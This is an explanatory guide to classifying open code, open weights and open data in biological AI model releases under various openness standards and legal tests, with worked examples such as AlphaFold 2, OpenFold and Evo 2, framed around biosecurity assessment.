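# Open code, open weights and open data in biological AI models: how to classify a release and judge what it means for biosecurity

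## What an AI model release contains, and what a biosecurity assessor asks about it

A biological AI model is a machine-learning system trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Researchers use these models to predict the shape of a protein, to estimate the effect of a mutation or to propose a molecule that might become a medicine. Universities build most of the publicly documented models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Academics usually publish a paper about their model, often with the program code and sometimes with the trained model for anyone to download.

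Biosecurity is the effort to prevent people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents. Biosecurity assessors ask whether a model release gives someone a dangerous ability that they did not have before. The answer depends partly on which parts of the model the developer published, and on what terms. A person who has only one part may be able to do a great deal with it, or nothing at all.

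### Biological models and general language models

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues) defines a biological model as one that trains on substantial quantities of biological data or can manipulate such data in a meaningful way. The second half of that definition could include a general chatbot that handles DNA sequences well. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes language models from biological tools mainly by whether they train on human text or biological data, which is an easier test to apply.

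A general language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, helps scientists by producing text, such as a summary of the literature on an enzyme or suggestions for why an experiment failed. A protein language model applies similar mathematics to sequences of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* describes how Meta trained one family of these models, ESM-2. The training program hides random amino acids in a protein sequence, the model predicts them from the ones still visible, and the program adjusts the model to make the right answer more likely. The training used roughly 65 million distinct sequences. Facebook AI Research's *Evolutionary Scale Modeling*, the package that contains ESM-2 and related models, offers models for ordinary tasks such as predicting how a variant affects a protein. Sandbrink classes protein language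 models as biological models despite their name, because they produce sequences rather than advice.

Structure-prediction models predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which can help a drug researcher find where a molecule might attach. Protein design models propose a sequence that should fold into a protein that binds to a given site on a target. Small-molecule design models propose compounds for conventional drugs that should bind to a target. Genomic language models work on DNA, and a geneticist might use one to estimate whether a mutation damages a gene. Research agents use a general language model to operate other software. An agent can choose a biological model, run it and explain the result to someone who could not have written the code.

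### The parts of a release

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how complete a release is, lists 17 components. Seven of them are enough for much of a biosecurity assessment.

A model's architecture specifies which calculations the model performs and in what order, but not the values of the internal numbers it uses. Training sets those values. A program repeatedly feeds the model examples, compares each output with the right answer and slightly adjusts millions of these numbers to reduce the error. The weights, which many papers call parameters, are the numbers as they stand when training ends. The training code is the software that prepares the data and carries out this process. The inference code is the software that loads the finished weights and runs the trained model on new inputs, which is called inference.

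The training data are the examples a model learns from. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. For example, they might fine-tune a general protein model to predict which proteins bind a particular metal. *The Model Openness Framework* groups fine-tuning data with the rest of the training data, but it helps for an assessor to ask about them separately, because a small specialised dataset can account for much of what a model is good at.

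Documentation includes the research paper, the model card (intended uses, test results, known risks) and the data card, which summarises a dataset. A data card can describe the kinds of sequences used in training without including the sequences themselves.

These parts can carry different licences. *The Model Openness Framework* points out that weights are data rather than software, so a software licence fits them badly. For example, NVIDIA's *deepmind / alphafold2* lists an Apache 2.0 licence for the code of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's structure-prediction model, and a Creative Commons licence for the weights.

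### One protein model, from data to prediction

AlphaFold 2 is a good worked example because it is harmless and another team rebuilt the parts that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had kept back. DeepMind published the inference code and the weights, but not the training code or the prepared training data. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) describe how they reconstructed both and trained a new model of the same design.

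AlphaFold 2 trained on about 132,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive built from decades of laboratory work. It also needed alignments, which are tables that line up a protein with its evolutionary relatives to show patterns across the family. The raw sequences were public too, but the finished alignments were not, and computing a single one can take hours. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) describes a replacement set of more than 16 million alignments, which it estimates took over four million hours of computation. Such a dataset alone does not let someone predict the structure of a new protein, but they can use it to study protein families or, if they also have the code and the machines, to train a model.

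Someone with only the training code can study how the model learns, but needs their own data to train it. The team that rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold had code, data and hardware, and its full training run took about 50,000 hours of work on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. The model reached about 90 percent of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 hours. On 90 test cases from an international structure-prediction contest, OpenFold averaged 73.8 points and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a gap well inside the margin of error.

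So DeepMind's decision to withhold two components delayed outsiders and cost them money, but did not stop them. Conditions were favourable, though, because the raw data were public and the AlphaFold 2 paper described the procedure in enough detail to copy. The team also used AlphaFold 2's published weights to predict structures for about 270,000 further proteins, then trained on those predictions, which helped to replace one of the withheld components. A model with private raw data, a paper with little detail and no public weights would be much harder to rebuild.

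Weights are a very large file of numbers, and making predictions with them requires code that matches the model's architecture. That code doesn't have to come from the original developer. For example, AlphaFold 2's weights run in OpenFold's code, and OpenFold's weights run in AlphaFold 2's code. Inference code without weights is less useful, because an untrained model's output is meaningless. Someone who has both the code and the weights can enter a sequence and get a predicted structure, using public sequence databases for the alignments, without needing the training data.

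Weights matter again at the next step, adaptation. *Interpreting forces as deep learning gradients improves quality of predicted protein structures* fine-tuned OpenFold's weights to make predicted structures more physically realistic. Each model took four chips about 12 days, or roughly 1,150 chip-hours, around two percent of the chip-hours in OpenFold's full training run. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuning also used smaller inputs to save memory. This work needed both weights and training code, and of the two, DeepMind had released only the weights. Until outsiders had a trainable version, only DeepMind could produce variants such as AlphaFold-Multimer, which it made by retraining the model on complexes of several proteins.

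A reader who has only the documentation cannot run the model. But the OpenFold team rebuilt the training procedure working from a published description, so an assessor who treats the paper as mere commentary will underrate it.

### Dual use and the two main worries

Biologists call research dual-use when the same work can bring benefit or cause harm. A prediction of how a mutation changes a protein might help a vaccine designer, and similar predictions might in principle help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. The label could loosely fit an enormous amount of biology, most of which carries minimal risk, so United States policy singles out "dual-use research of concern". Pannu and colleagues quote its definition as work that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. They recommend a similar narrowing for AI, in which evaluators examine what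 a model can do instead of checking it against a list of pathogens, and start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic. They also think it important to ask how much a model adds to the risk from existing technologies, such as search engines. Assessors call this added risk the marginal risk.

Sandbrink distinguishes two ways AI could increase biological risk. It could lower the skill a person needs to cause harm, so that more people could do it. It could also raise the worst harm possible by helping experts design biological agents more dangerous than any now known. In 2023 he associated the first risk mainly with general language models and the second mainly with biological models.

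That division has become harder to maintain. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, Halstead thought scientific novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully, because they would need both scientific knowledge and programming skill. He also expected general AI systems to supply those skills eventually. By July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warned that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a research workflow, making biological capabilities more accessible. This is a preliminary judgement, not a measurement, but it means the assessor also has to consider people who might benefit from a published biological model even though they could never have run it themselves. Halstead's view that most biological tools present limited risk is still relevant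 to keeping the assessment proportionate.

Someone must also make the organism or molecule that a model has designed, and test it, before anyone knows whether it does what the model predicted, as both Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* and National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) stress. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written protocols leave out. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review a randomised trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve completion, although participants with access got somewhat further on intermediate steps. In another study, which used computer-based tasks, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate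 as novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues also report a later analysis, according to which the field overstates the tacit-knowledge barrier. The trial tested general language models that are now more than a year old, so it is better evidence that laboratory work is a real obstacle than of how long it will remain one.

### What the assessor asks

An assessor needs to know what a model can do, and then five things about its release: who can obtain the capability, what it costs them, whether the developer can detect or stop misuse, whether the developer can withdraw the release, and whether outsiders can check the developer's claims about the model.

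A biosecurity assessor first asks what capability people can access, rather than which files were released, because a model can be sold as a service with every component closed. Companies increasingly offer biological design this way, through websites and programming interfaces. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) observes that these services give fairly open access to what a model can do while the weights and data stay hidden.

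The computing, data and skill needed to work with a model change over time, so any estimate of them needs a date. For example, retraining AlphaFold 2 once required four million hours of computation for the alignments alone, but OpenFold then published its alignments for other teams to download.

A developer's control over a model depends mostly on where the model runs. A developer who keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. DeepMind can do none of this when a laboratory runs AlphaFold 2 on its own machines. A developer can also shut down a hosted service, but deleting a download page does not remove the copies people have already made. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, says that advanced models with downloadable weights cannot be contained once released.

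The need to check a developer's claims, however, favors openness. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* studied proteins that switch between two shapes, and its analysis depended on whether AlphaFold 2 had seen both shapes in training. DeepMind had not published its training set, so the study searched OpenFold's list instead and found all of its proteins there. That is a reasonable substitute, but it is evidence about a different model's training set. An outsider would have the same difficulty checking a developer's claim to have left out hazardous data. NTI says that restricting access in general may block some misuse but may also leave people outside the company knowing less about what the model can do.

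An assessor can't rely on the label "open source", because people use it in different senses. Ahdritz and colleagues call DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 "open-source" in the same paper in which they list the training code and data missing from it. Halstead uses the term for tools that users can download, modify and run. AlphaFold 2 qualifies in both senses, but an assessor can't infer from the label what retraining it would cost or whether anyone can inspect its training data. Halstead's sense would imply that the developer has given up control, but only to a reader who knows he meant that sense. It is less clear whether the model's successor, AlphaFold 3, counts as open source. Its inference code is public, but the terms in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* permit use of the weights only by people who received them directly from Google. Someone who looks only at the code may call the model open, even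 though users have to ask Google for the weights before they can run it.

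## Choosing a definition of open code, open weights and open data

Two people may agree on every fact about AlphaFold 3's release and disagree about whether it is open only because they apply different standards. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), a collection of developers' public statements about misuse, uses "open source" for a tool whose code the public can obtain and modify, and records open weights separately. AlphaFold 3's code is public, so it might count as open source by that standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source software, also requires public weights and a good deal more, so AlphaFold 3 does not meet its standard.

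The European Commission, the United States government, the research group Epoch AI and researchers at the Linux Foundation have published other standards. These differ in which parts of a release they cover and in how they treat a licence that lets people download a file but limits what they may do with it.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024 and still presents that version. The definition starts from four freedoms in the Free Software Definition. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

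Permission alone would not achieve much, because a program is hard to modify without its source code. For software, the Initiative therefore requires developers to provide the "preferred form" for making modifications, which is the code a programmer would edit. For machine learning, it decided that the equivalent is code, weights and data information.

The code requirement covers everything used to train and run the system, including the programs that filtered the data, the settings of the training run and the inference code. The developer must publish all of it under a licence the Initiative has approved. The weights must be available under approved "terms". The Initiative chose that vaguer word because it is legally unsettled whether copyright applies to weights, but the Initiative still expects an explicit statement that the weights are free for everyone to use.

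Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must explain where all the data came from and how it selected, labelled, processed and filtered them, including any data it cannot share. It must also list the publicly available data and any data that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get them. For a protein model trained on a public archive, the developer would name the archive, state which entries it used and explain what it did to them before training.

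The Initiative applies the same requirements to weights on their own as to a whole system, so "open source weights" must come with the code and the data information behind them. "Open weights" usually means weights that the public can download and run, with or without that code and information. An assessor who treats the two terms as synonyms will credit many releases with documentation that their developers never published.

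According to the questions and answers in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, would probably pass if its developers changed its legal terms.

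None of these is a biological model, and the Open Source Initiative does not review or certify individual systems, so anyone assessing a protein model has to apply the definition themselves. The Initiative has published a checklist, but warns that it is not an operating manual and lists the checklist's focus on generative AI as a known limitation. The checklist may therefore not fully suit a model that predicts the effect of a mutation.

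The definition contains no safety requirements. The Initiative treats responsible development as a separate issue and says that nothing in the definition prevents a developer from taking precautions. But the definition does rule out licences that forbid harmful uses, because it requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. A biological model released under such a licence does not qualify for the label.

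### Whether the training data must be public

The Initiative's definition requires a developer to publish all of a model's code and weights, but not all of its training data. The exception for training data was the most disputed point in the drafting, and the Initiative defends it with one argument about how people modify models and another about the law.

Programmers change software by editing its source code and rebuilding the program. Researchers who adapt a trained model usually start from its weights and train it further on their own data. The Initiative concludes that training data are not the equivalent of source code. It adds that programmers can reliably rebuild software from its source, whereas even the creators of a large model struggle to repeat a training run exactly. During the drafting, volunteer groups examined what people needed to modify AI systems and ranked the code for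 training and data processing above the data.

The legal argument is that many developers may lawfully train on data that they may not pass on. Privacy law protects medical records, for example, and some rules on Indigenous knowledge do not fit open licences. Even "public domain" means different things in different countries. All Things Open makes the same point about European copyright law, whose exceptions let developers train on protected material but not redistribute it. A rule that all data must be public could therefore push developers into breaking the law, and would exclude medical models altogether. The Initiative's alternative is a description detailed enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

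The Initiative sorts training data into four classes and treats each differently:

- Open data, which anyone may copy, modify and pass on. The developer must share them.
- Public data, which others can inspect for as long as they stay online. The developer must say where to find them.
- Obtainable data, which others can get from a third party, possibly for a fee. The developer must again say where.
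- Unshareable data, which the developer cannot release for "explainable reasons" such as privacy. The developer must describe them in detail.

This list comes from the questions and answers and is stricter than the definition, which requires only a list of the public data and directions for obtaining them. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations that manage open source software, summarises the rule as a complete list of the data plus the dataset "when allowed". On that reading, a developer that could lawfully publish its data but prefers not to would fail, although an assessor who has read only the definition might pass it.

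The requirement also became stricter during drafting. Version 0.0.7.1, an early draft of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, required a description of the training data and listed the datasets themselves as optional. The final version adds the test of whether a skilled person could build an equivalent system, and requires developers to say where others can get the public and third-party data.

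Critics thought this was still too weak. Barker (2024) argues that nobody can effectively study or modify an AI system without its complete training data, and reports that most participants in a discussion at OggCamp, a British open source event, agreed. One participant compared training data to a programmer's private notes, which nobody expects to see with a finished program, but others rejected the analogy. Another critic, in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, rejects a comparison between training data and the proprietary system libraries that some open source programs rely on. A user can run the text editor Emacs on Apple's operating system and check that it behaves correctly. The critic replies that training data determine a model's output in a way that libraries do not determine a program's.

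Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objects that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a model without its training sets. He also criticizes how the Initiative developed the definition. It had decided that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless, and he thinks this gave too much influence to companies that wanted the label for systems they had already built. He would have published the text as recommendations. He is less certain about what the definition should require. He considers public, freely licensed training data the ideal, but thinks it may take a decade to settle the requirement and allows that some compromise might be acceptable.

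The Initiative replies that its software definition also made full reproducibility possible without requiring it. A strict rule would limit open source AI to the few models that developers can train on open data alone. A contributor to *Training data access*, another thread on the Initiative's forum, expects that such a rule would leave few open source models beyond toy examples and research models of limited use. The Initiative also points out that anyone who dislikes the unshareable data can use the published code to retrain the model without that data.

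*Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* proposes a compromise. Developers would have to release their datasets, but the licences would not have to be fully open, at least for a transitional period, as long as people could access the data. The proposal is modelled on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system whose maintainers keep fully free software in one collection and less free software in others.

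AlphaFold 2 provides some evidence for both sides. OpenFold is roughly the kind of rebuilding that the Initiative expects data information to make possible. The critics could point to the study of proteins that switch between two shapes, which had to use OpenFold's training list instead of DeepMind's. A complete list from DeepMind would have been enough for that study because the structures are public. If the data had been private, an outsider would have learned very little from a list of names.

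The forum contributor's worry about practicality also applies less to parts of biology than to chatbots, which learn from large amounts of copyrighted text. The Protein Data Bank, which anyone can download, was the most widely used training dataset among the biological models that Epoch AI surveyed. Many protein models could probably meet a strict data rule easily, though a model trained on patients' genomes could not.

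Neither argument covers data that a developer withholds because they are hazardous. The Initiative's examples of unshareable data concern privacy, copyright and Indigenous knowledge. Security might also count as an explainable reason, but the developer would still have to describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system, and might have good grounds for refusing that too. Acting responsibly could therefore prevent the developer's model from meeting the definition.

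### The Model Openness Framework

The Initiative's definition classifies a release as either open or not, while *The Model Openness Framework* grades it. The framework also separates completeness from openness, which people tend to conflate when they call a model "open". Completeness is how many of the framework's 17 components the developer has published. Openness is whether the licence on each component lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it. If a developer publishes every component under a restrictive licence, the release is complete but not open.

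The framework has three classes, and each includes everything in the one below. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's group for AI projects, sets formal requirements for each. Class III, Open Model, is the lowest and requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. Class II, Open Tooling Model, adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, along with the evaluation data and supporting software. Class I, Open Science Model, adds a full research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and copies of the weights saved partway through training.

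Class III does not require inference code, even though nobody can run a model without it. The developer does have to publish the architecture as code, however, so a competent programmer could write the rest. For biosecurity purposes, the lowest class therefore already includes nearly everything a capable user needs. The higher classes are more useful to scientists who want to check or reproduce the work. Because the scale does not measure risk, an assessor cannot conclude that a Class III release is the least risky just because it is the least open.

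A release gets no class under the framework if any required component has a restrictive licence, however much the developer has published. *The Model Openness Framework* contrasts GPT-J, a language model with an approved open licence, with BLOOM, whose licence restricts its use. It calls BLOOM "source-available", a software term for code that people can read but not freely reuse. It also cites a finding that about 65 percent of models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had no licence. Those models could not qualify either, because the framework requires an explicit open licence for weights.

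Class I makes an exception for training data, which must be released but may carry any licence or none. LF AI & Data also let developers link to raw data elsewhere online if they supply the processing code, and ask them to document any limits on sharing due to privacy or sensitivity. A critic of the Initiative complained in *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* that even the framework's highest class does not require openly licensed data.

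The same critic placed the Initiative's draft at Class II. Version 1.0 fits that class only approximately, because it requires the code that prepared the data, which the framework reserves for Class I, and more information about the data than a data card does. The Open Source Initiative describes its requirements as a bar laid over the framework's range of classes.

In the specification, LF AI & Data require developers to include a configuration file that lists the release's components and the licence for each. Where a developer has written one, even an assessor who has no interest in the grade can conveniently start an inspection with this file, although it records only what the developer claims.

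### Access levels and tags

Both of these standards concern the freedom to reuse a model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, focuses more on how people can access one. It ranks release options from least to most open. At the lowest level, nobody outside the developer can use the model. The next levels allow use through a website or app, then use through a programming interface (API), then fine-tuning through an API, and the weights stay with the developer at all of these levels. Models with downloadable weights rank higher, and the highest level is for models whose weights, code and data are all available without restrictions on use.

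The ladder is easy to explain to a policymaker, and it marks where a developer loses control, which is the step from the last kind of API access to downloadable weights. It works less well when a developer releases components out of order. For example, a university might publish its training data and training code but offer the finished model only through a website. The model would belong on the level for hosted access, which correctly describes the university's weights but doesn't reflect that a well-equipped laboratory could train its own copy.

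Epoch AI avoids this problem in its latest database of biological models by giving each model as many tags as apply. It has seven:

- Open inference code: the public can get the code needed to run the model.
- Open training code: the developer has shared the code used to train it.
- Open weights: the developer has released the weights, so others can use the model without retraining it.
- Open data: the training dataset is available.
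- API access: users can query the model through a programming interface, typically with some access controls.
- Web interface: users can reach the model through a browser.
- Unreleased: a publication describes the model, but the public has no access to it.

A model can have open weights without open data, or the reverse. The university's model would get the tags for training code, data and web interface, so an assessor would see that someone could rebuild it. The tags also separate inference code from weights, which matters because Epoch AI found that developers publish code much more often than weights.

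These short definitions leave some cases unclear. Epoch AI does not specify whether a model has "open data" if its developer only names a public archive, or whether the developer must also publish the prepared dataset. The difference between the two can be large for a model that needs alignments, such as AlphaFold 2.

The tags do not include licences either, although the database has a separate field for notes. An earlier Epoch AI database, which covered 368 models in June 2025, did include them. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* divides downloadable weights into unrestricted, restricted use and non-commercial. The newer database gives all three the same tag, so anyone who compares the two databases has to merge the older categories first.

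### Legal tests in the European Union and the United States

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's legal duties depend partly on whether its model is open source. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers based outside the Union must also appoint a representative there. The Act exempts developers from these duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and how to use it. *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025), published on 18 July, explains how the Commission interprets this wording.

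Even under the exemption, developers of open source models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, because an open licence reveals little about either. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

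To qualify, the licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it permits only non-commercial or research use, forbids redistribution, or requires a new agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The developer also may not make money from access. The Commission counts charging companies while letting academics use the model for free as making money, and also hosting the model only on a website with paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts too, unless the developer does so strictly for the model's security and without commercial gain.

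The Commission allows more safety measures than the Open Source Initiative does. It accepts checks on users' identity if they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It also allows licence terms that restrict uses with a significant risk to public safety, if the terms are proportionate and objective. A model whose developer verified every user and prohibited dangerous applications could therefore count as open source under European law but not under the Initiative's definition. The Commission also doesn't require developers to release the training code or data information that the Initiative requires.

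Most biological models probably fall outside these rules. As an indicative test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Epoch AI finds values between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP for biological models whose developers report training computation, so a few exceed the threshold. But a model that produces protein sequences does not generate language in the Commission's sense, which covers text, computer code and speech. The guidelines also list narrow models that are out of scope whatever their size, such as models for playing chess or modelling the weather. A protein model seems to belong with these, though the Commission does not mention one. The Commission also allows that a model may meet the test without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting it. A model that combined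 biological design with fluent conversation could well be in scope.

The exemption usually doesn't matter for a narrow biological model, because the duties it would lift don't apply to the model anyway. A developer who says that its protein model is "open source under the AI Act" is describing the model's licence, which doesn't imply that a regulator has reviewed the model.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the guidelines, the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of it.

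The United States has no equivalent test in force. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to examine powerful models with "widely available" weights. The order's example was weights posted publicly on the internet, so the phrase is close to the ordinary meaning of open weights and does not depend on the licence. In July 2024, the NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict such weights for the time being. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the term now matters mainly for reading documents from that period.

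The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required at least tens of billions of parameters and usefulness across many contexts, which left out most biological models. But the order set an interim reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, one-thousandth of its threshold for other models. The Commission later used the same number to identify general-purpose models, but added a language requirement that most biological models don't meet. An assessor who sees 10^23 in a policy document needs to check which rule it comes from.

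### One release under each standard

A hypothetical university laboratory trains a model to predict which mutations make industrial enzymes more stable. It publishes the inference code and the training code under an approved open source licence. Anyone can download the weights without logging in, but their licence allows only non-commercial use. The laboratory describes the training data in detail in a paper but does not release them.

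| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative, version 1.0 | Not open source AI | The weights' licence excludes commercial use. Withholding the data would also count against the release if the laboratory could lawfully share them. |
| Critics' stricter rule | Not open source AI | The data are not public, and the weights' licence is restricted. |
| *The Model Openness Framework* | No class | The weights lack an open licence. With one, the release could reach Class II but not Class I. |
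| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Downloadable weights | The public can run the model on its own machines. |
| Epoch AI, current tags | Open inference code, open training code, open weights | The tags do not cover licences. "Open data" does not apply. |
| Epoch AI, older categories | Open weights (non-commercial) | The licence determines the category. |
| Shiying. H and ptnhean | Open source and open weights | The public can obtain and modify the code, and can download the weights. |
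| European Commission | Probably outside the rules | The model is not general-purpose. If it were, the non-commercial licence would rule out the exemption. |
| NTIA, 2024 (historical) | Widely available weights | The weights are on the public internet, although the model is too narrow for the order's main definition. |

The same release is "open source" in one row and "not open source" in two others, although the facts are not in dispute. Most of the "not open source" classifications result from one clause in the weights' licence.

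That clause matters a great deal to a company that wants to use the model in a product, but much less to a biosecurity assessor, because a ban on commercial use is unlikely to deter someone who intends to cause harm. If the laboratory removed the clause, the release could move from no class to Class II under *The Model Openness Framework* and might also satisfy the Initiative, but the change would not affect what people who download the file are able to do with it.

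Now suppose the laboratory had let people use the model only through a website, with no download. The Initiative would still call it "not open source AI", and *The Model Openness Framework* would still award no class. Yet the laboratory would have kept the control that it gives up with a download. So a verdict on openness can change without any change in risk, and two releases can get the same verdict even though the developer keeps control of the model in only one of them.

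The standards were designed for other purposes, so this doesn't make them wrong. The Initiative's definition suits a funder or public body that wants to pay only for models that everyone can reuse. *The Model Openness Framework* is better for a journal or research programme that wants to know how much of a project others could check and repeat. The Safety Report's ladder quickly shows who holds the weights, and Epoch AI's tags work well for counting releases across a field. A company's lawyers need the Commission's test if the model might be general-purpose.

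A biosecurity assessor needs to record each component in a separate field, much as Epoch AI does, with its licence alongside. Inference code and training code should have separate fields because inference code lets people run a model, while training code helps them build or adapt one. Weights are open if the public can download them and run them on its own machines, whatever the licence says. Data are open only if the public can obtain the actual training data. Data information needs its own field because a good description of the data may let a skilled team rebuild a model even when the developer has withheld the data. If a developer sends weights only to approved applicants, the assessor also needs to record who can get them and how.

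The assessor can still write "open source AI" in the report, as long as they name the standard beside it. For the enzyme model, the entry would be open inference code, open training code, open weights with a non-commercial licence, no open data, and detailed data information. This entry gives more information than any single verdict in the table, and a reader could work out most of the verdicts from it.

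## Checking what a release really contains

For a real model, an assessor has to collect the facts that the enzyme example supplied. They come from a paper, a code repository (an online folder that keeps a program's files and their history), a download page for the weights and sometimes another for the data. These sources can be inconsistent, and any of them can be out of date.

Each link to data or code is worth opening, even if the paper clearly states what is available. *Open and Sustainable AI* (Farrell, Adamidi and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI practice in the life sciences, reports that peer reviewers often ignore such links and judge only the text, so a paper can pass review with a link that no reviewer has opened.

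Evo 2 is a good model to practise on because its developers released much more than most do. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed this genomic language model with partners including Stanford University and NVIDIA, and trained it on the DNA of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues call the model "fully open" and say they have released its weights, training code, inference code and training dataset. Their paper first appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published it in March 2026, according to the press release *With Evo 2, AI can model and design the genetic code for* (2026).

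Before opening any links, the assessor writes down the exact name and version of the model and the date of the inspection. Then they check the code, the weights and the data, in that order.

### Code

The link to the code may be dead or lead to a repository that contains only a promise to add the code later. In either case, it makes sense to search for copies before recording the code as unavailable, because someone may have copied the repository while it was public.

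If a release includes code, the assessor next checks whether it is inference code, training code or both. Developers may keep the two in different places. The *Evo 2* page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, says that the project's main repository is for running the model and directs anyone who wants to train it to a separate program, Savanna, or to NVIDIA's BioNeMo software. An assessor who looked only at the main repository would wrongly record the training code as missing. An assessor could just as easily make the opposite mistake and record "open code" for a repository that can only run a model.

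The assessor also looks for the code that prepared the data, for example by removing duplicates or cutting long sequences into pieces. A repository can contain a complete training program but lack this code, and an outsider would then have to guess how to turn the raw data into something the program can read.

Then the assessor tries to run the code on a harmless input. Farrell and colleagues describe many life-science methods as disconnected scripts with few instructions. Even when developers have published everything, outsiders may find it impractical to recreate the software environment, meaning the specific versions of other programs that the code needs. The BioModelsML project met many time-consuming obstacles of this kind when it tried to assemble a collection of reproducible models from public sources. Developers often don't document their hardware, so an outsider with enough computing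 power may still be unable to run the model.

Evo 2's developers provide a short test and list the hardware each version needs. The largest version, with 40 billion parameters, requires several NVIDIA H100 chips, which are made for data centres. The 7-billion-parameter version runs on any supported graphics processor. The smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, needs a more specialised chip because it uses a number format that older chips don't support. An assessor therefore can't assume that the smallest version is the easiest to run.

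If the test fails, the code is still public, so the right entry would be something like "public, did not run", with the date, the hardware and the error message. A skilled programmer might be able to repair the code, which makes a failed test weak evidence that nobody can use the model.

Finally, the assessor records the code's licence. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source projects, lists Apache 2.0 for a copy of Evo 2's repository, a permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification. Some repositories have no licence, which the assessor records as "none declared". Outsiders then lack clear permission to reuse the code, but the missing licence doesn't stop them from downloading it.

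### Weights

Installing a model's software does not necessarily install its weights. Version 0.6.0 of the Evo 2 package is about 46 kilobytes, while the weights file on Arc Institute's *evo2_7b* page is 13.8 gigabytes. The assessor has to download the weights separately and check that the file is complete.

The file's size is a quick check on what it contains. This version of Evo 2 has about 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, so its file should be about 14 gigabytes. If the file were only a few megabytes, it might be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with another model.

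The assessor also notes whether the site asks for a login, an application or acceptance of terms before the download, since the licence may not mention these conditions. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Prov-GigaPath, a model for analysing images of tissue. Its weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, but people must fill in a form to get them, and the form allows only research use.

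Developers often release several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different training runs or stages. Brixi and colleagues describe two sizes of Evo 2. The model card on Arc Institute's *Evo 2* page lists five checkpoints in three sizes, and PyPI lists eight in four sizes. The three found only on PyPI are a 20-billion-parameter version, a 7-billion-parameter version that handles sequences of intermediate length, and another fine-tuned on the genomes of Microviridae, a family of viruses that infect bacteria. Each checkpoint needs its own line in the record, because a safety test in the paper is evidence only about the versions tested.

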